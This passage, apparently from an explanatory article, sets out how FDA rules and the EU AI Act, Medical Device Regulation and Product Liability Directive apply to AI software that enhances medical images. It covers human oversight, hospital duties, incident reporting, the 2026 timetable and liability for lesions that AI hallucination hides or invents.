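Delfino and colleagues work at the FDA, but their paper says it does not represent FDA policy. They call it essential for readers to know that AI has enhanced an image, which is expert advice and does not legally require hospitals to label images. The FDA researchers' definition of hallucination and their sFRC check are also research rather than rules. FDA guidance has more authority because it sets out the agency's current thinking, but it is not binding in itself either. The ban on image processing in exempt software is binding because Congress put it in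 the statute.

### When European law counts the software as high-risk

The AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, AI in a medical device is high-risk if it is itself a device or a safety component of one, and if the device must be assessed by a notified body, an independent organisation authorised to check products. Most AI-enabled devices, including diagnostic imaging software, need that assessment. Some devices in the lowest risk class do not, because their manufacturers can self-certify.

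A separately sold denoising program is a device in its own right, so it will usually be high-risk. A network built into a scanner may count only if it is a safety component. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of functions such as performance optimisation or quality control. A manufacturer might claim this exclusion for its reconstruction network, but the amendment includes any AI system whose "failure or malfunctioning" would endanger health, and erasing a metastasis can do that.

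The manufacturer could still argue that a network that hallucinates has not malfunctioned because it is working as designed. This argument seems weak, since a scan that hides a tumour has failed at its purpose, but the text does not settle the matter. The hospital should ask the supplier to state in writing how it classifies the software and why.

*Guiding AI in radiology*, a statement from the European Society of Radiology (Kotter, Akinci D'Antonoli et al., 2025), mentions an exemption in the EU AI Act for narrow procedural tasks and tasks that prepare for human checking. The exemption applies only to a separate list of high-risk uses in Annex III, such as employment and education. It therefore does not remove a medical device from the high-risk category, even if the device performs a task such as denoising that might seem to qualify.

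The AI Act applies in addition to the EU's Medical Device Regulation. The notified body checks the AI Act's requirements as part of the device assessment, so manufacturers do not need a separate one. Team-NB, an association of notified bodies, says the amendments did not change this procedure, but warns that its members may need a new designation to carry it out.

The European Commission can also limit some AI Act requirements where the device rules already protect patients equally well. This power covers Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, so it could affect the manufacturer's human oversight duty in Article 14 but not the hospital's duties in Article 26.

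### The timetable after the 2026 amendments

The Official Journal published the amendments on 24 July 2026. They moved the start of the high-risk duties for AI in regulated products, including medical devices, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The amendments enter into force. Hospitals must support their staff's AI literacy but need not guarantee a particular level |
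| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify where device rules can replace AI Act requirements |
| 28 January 2028 | Deadline for existing medical device notified bodies to apply for designation under the AI Act |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties begin for AI in medical devices, including Articles 14 and 26 |
| 2 August 2030 | Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply |

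Many scanners will remain exempt from the new duties after August 2028. If a manufacturer has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before that date, the European Union lets it keep selling the same design without meeting those duties. A hospital that buys a new scanner in 2029 could therefore receive software not designed to satisfy Article 14. The exemption also covers the hospital's own duties for that system.

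A significant change to the design ends the exemption, and suppliers and regulators may disagree about which software updates are significant. Public hospitals should ask a lawyer whether the 2030 deadline applies to them. The simplest protection is to require the Article 14 abilities in the purchase contract, however old the design is.

The timetable could change again. In December 2025, the Commission proposed making the device rules the main framework and applying the AI Act to medical devices only to a limited extent. The European Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027, according to the Council of the EU (2026). The trade association MedTech Europe considers the proposed revision the best remaining chance to remove the parallel requirements.

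Article 50 imposes one relevant duty before 2028. Providers of AI that generates synthetic images must mark the output in a machine-readable way, and systems already on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The duty could apply to a synthetic CT or a generated contrast image. It is less likely to apply to light denoising, because the article exempts software that does not substantially alter its input.

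### Article 14 when the error is invisible

Article 14 requires the provider, normally the manufacturer, to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. The oversight measures must be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. The provider can build some measures into the product, and the hospital may have to carry out others. The 2026 amendments did not change the article's wording.

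Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto (2025), in *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability*, note that the article gives little detail on how to make oversight effective. They read it as barring full automation of systems that are too risky. But it does not require approval of each output, so supervising the system may be enough for some uses. Overseers need several abilities, all hard to provide when the finished image shows no sign of an error.

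To help users understand the system's limits, the supplier should say which lesions its tests covered, at what size and dose, and which patients were missing from the training data. Kotter and colleagues recommend model cards, short documents that describe a model's development, capabilities and limitations. For reconstruction software, a useful card would also list the scanner settings at which small lesions began to disappear.

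To notice anomalies, overseers need something to compare the altered image with. If the product deletes the measurements and offers no conventional series, the hospital should ask the supplier how overseers could notice an erased lesion.

The article requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias. Training may achieve that, but it does not enable them to see which structures in an image are false, so a training certificate does not show that the hospital has dealt with hallucinations.

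**Interpreting the output correctly.** At a minimum, the radiologist has to know that software altered the image, and which version and strength it used.

Overseers must be able to disregard or reverse the AI's output in a particular case. If a button only turns off denoising for the next patient, the current patient still needs a fallback image.

The article mentions a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings the system to a safe state. For a scanner, that state would be the conventional protocol the hospital keeps ready. In radiotherapy, it could mean postponing treatment.

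A manufacturer might argue that providing a second series for every scan is excessive, because the law only requires measures that are "appropriate and proportionate". This argument is reasonable when an error would hardly affect care, but much less convincing when a false lesion could lead to surgery. The Commission must issue guidelines on these requirements, which may clarify how much a manufacturer has to provide.

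### Who should oversee and who must report

The European Society of Radiology wants regulations to define the professional role of the person who oversees each application. As a general principle, it says this person should have adequate training for the task the AI performs. Kotter and colleagues say that AI for acquiring, processing and interpreting images "may require radiologist oversight".

The word "may" allows for other professions. Under the society's own principle, a medical physicist is the better choice when a synthetic CT is used only to calculate dose. A radiologist has to judge whether a denoised liver scan is safe to use for diagnosis. The statement comes from a group of radiologists, so it is a professional position rather than a neutral comparison of which profession oversees best.

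The society also calls for research into how much mental load people can carry before their oversight stops being effective, and for ways to measure the quality of oversight. It argues that users must not be solely responsible for monitoring products after sale, because departments lack the resources and some harms only show up in large populations. A missed cancer, for example, may not be discovered for a long time.

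Article 26 of the EU AI Act treats the hospital as the "deployer", the organisation that uses the system. The hospital must follow the supplier's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, check that the input data it controls are suitable, and monitor the system's operation. It must also keep the logs under its control for at least six months. It should keep them longer, because an erased lesion may only become obvious on the next year's scan.

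Kotter and colleagues include informing patients among these duties. The Act imposes that duty for the uses listed in Annex III, so it does not automatically cover image-altering devices, although national law may require that patients be informed.

Reporting rules differ more sharply between the two systems. Under the FDA's medical device reporting regulation, an American hospital has ten working days to report a death that a device may have caused or contributed to, and must notify both the agency and the manufacturer. It normally reports a serious injury only to the manufacturer. It does not have to report a malfunction that harmed nobody, so it would not have to report an error like the one in the Bern hip scan if a radiologist corrected it before surgery.

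It should still tell the manufacturer, because manufacturers must report malfunctions that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if they happened again, and they can only report the ones they know about.

In Europe, the Medical Device Regulation gives manufacturers up to 15 days to report a serious incident, and less for a death or a serious threat to public health. Once Article 26 of the AI Act applies, hospitals will also have to inform the provider and the authorities when they identify a risk. This duty could cover a near miss like the Bern error, because a risk can exist before anyone is hurt.

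### Who answers for an error nobody could see

Neither the FDA's clearance nor Article 14 determines who compensates an injured patient. Medical liability usually depends on fault, and courts ask experts whether the doctor met the accepted standard of care. Suppose the radiologist in Bern had only the accelerated series, and a surgeon then operated on healthy cartilage. If other competent radiologists would have reported the same damage, it is hard to call this one negligent.

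Giorgetti and colleagues argue that physicians should not carry the whole burden when their oversight is only nominal. They imagine a clinic that introduces an accurate decision support system, makes physicians its "controllers" and gives them more patients because checking takes less time. The physicians end up accepting whatever the system suggests. Several parties may share liability for a resulting error, but the physician risks bearing more than a fair share and becoming a "liability sponge" that protects the manufacturer and the hospital.

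There are good arguments for keeping some responsibility with physicians. They know the patient's symptoms and can request another test, and they would have less reason to look for contradictions if they could always blame the software. In an editorial, which has no legal force, Giorgetti and colleagues accept that greater involvement in a decision normally brings greater responsibility, but they admit that nobody has yet established how to weigh each party's share.

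They also contrast decision support with X-rays, which they say merely "capture" the patient's state and leave the physician to interpret it. Image-altering software does not fit this contrast, because it adds learned assumptions to an image that still looks like a simple capture. The case for protecting the physician is therefore stronger for this software than for written recommendations, which the physician at least knows are recommendations.

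A fair decision would depend on what each party knew and could have done. A radiologist who ignored a conventional series open on the next screen is more at fault than one who never had it. The hospital should be held responsible if it removed that series, left the radiologist no time to use it, or ran the software outside its approved uses, and the manufacturer if it hid a known weakness or changed the software without adequate notice. A log of which images the radiologist could open would help a court distinguish these situations.

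If nobody was careless, a system based only on fault may leave the patient without compensation. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. The patient still has to show that the product was defective, and a manufacturer may argue that an occasional hallucination is an unavoidable limitation that it disclosed.

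The table lists the main duties. Those in the European column apply if the software is high-risk and not covered by the exemption for older designs.

| Who | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Obtain clearance for the stated use; monitor and report adverse events, corrections and removals | Pass the device assessment, which will include the AI Act from August 2028; provide the means of oversight and disclose known limits; report serious incidents |
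| Hospital | Report deaths and serious injuries linked to devices within ten working days | Support staff's AI literacy now; from August 2028, follow the instructions, assign competent overseers, monitor use, keep logs and report risks |
| Clinician | Meet the standard of care; the FDA sets no separate duty to review alterations | Meet the standard of care and carry out the oversight that the hospital assigns; a radiologist who runs a practice also has the hospital's duties under the AI Act |
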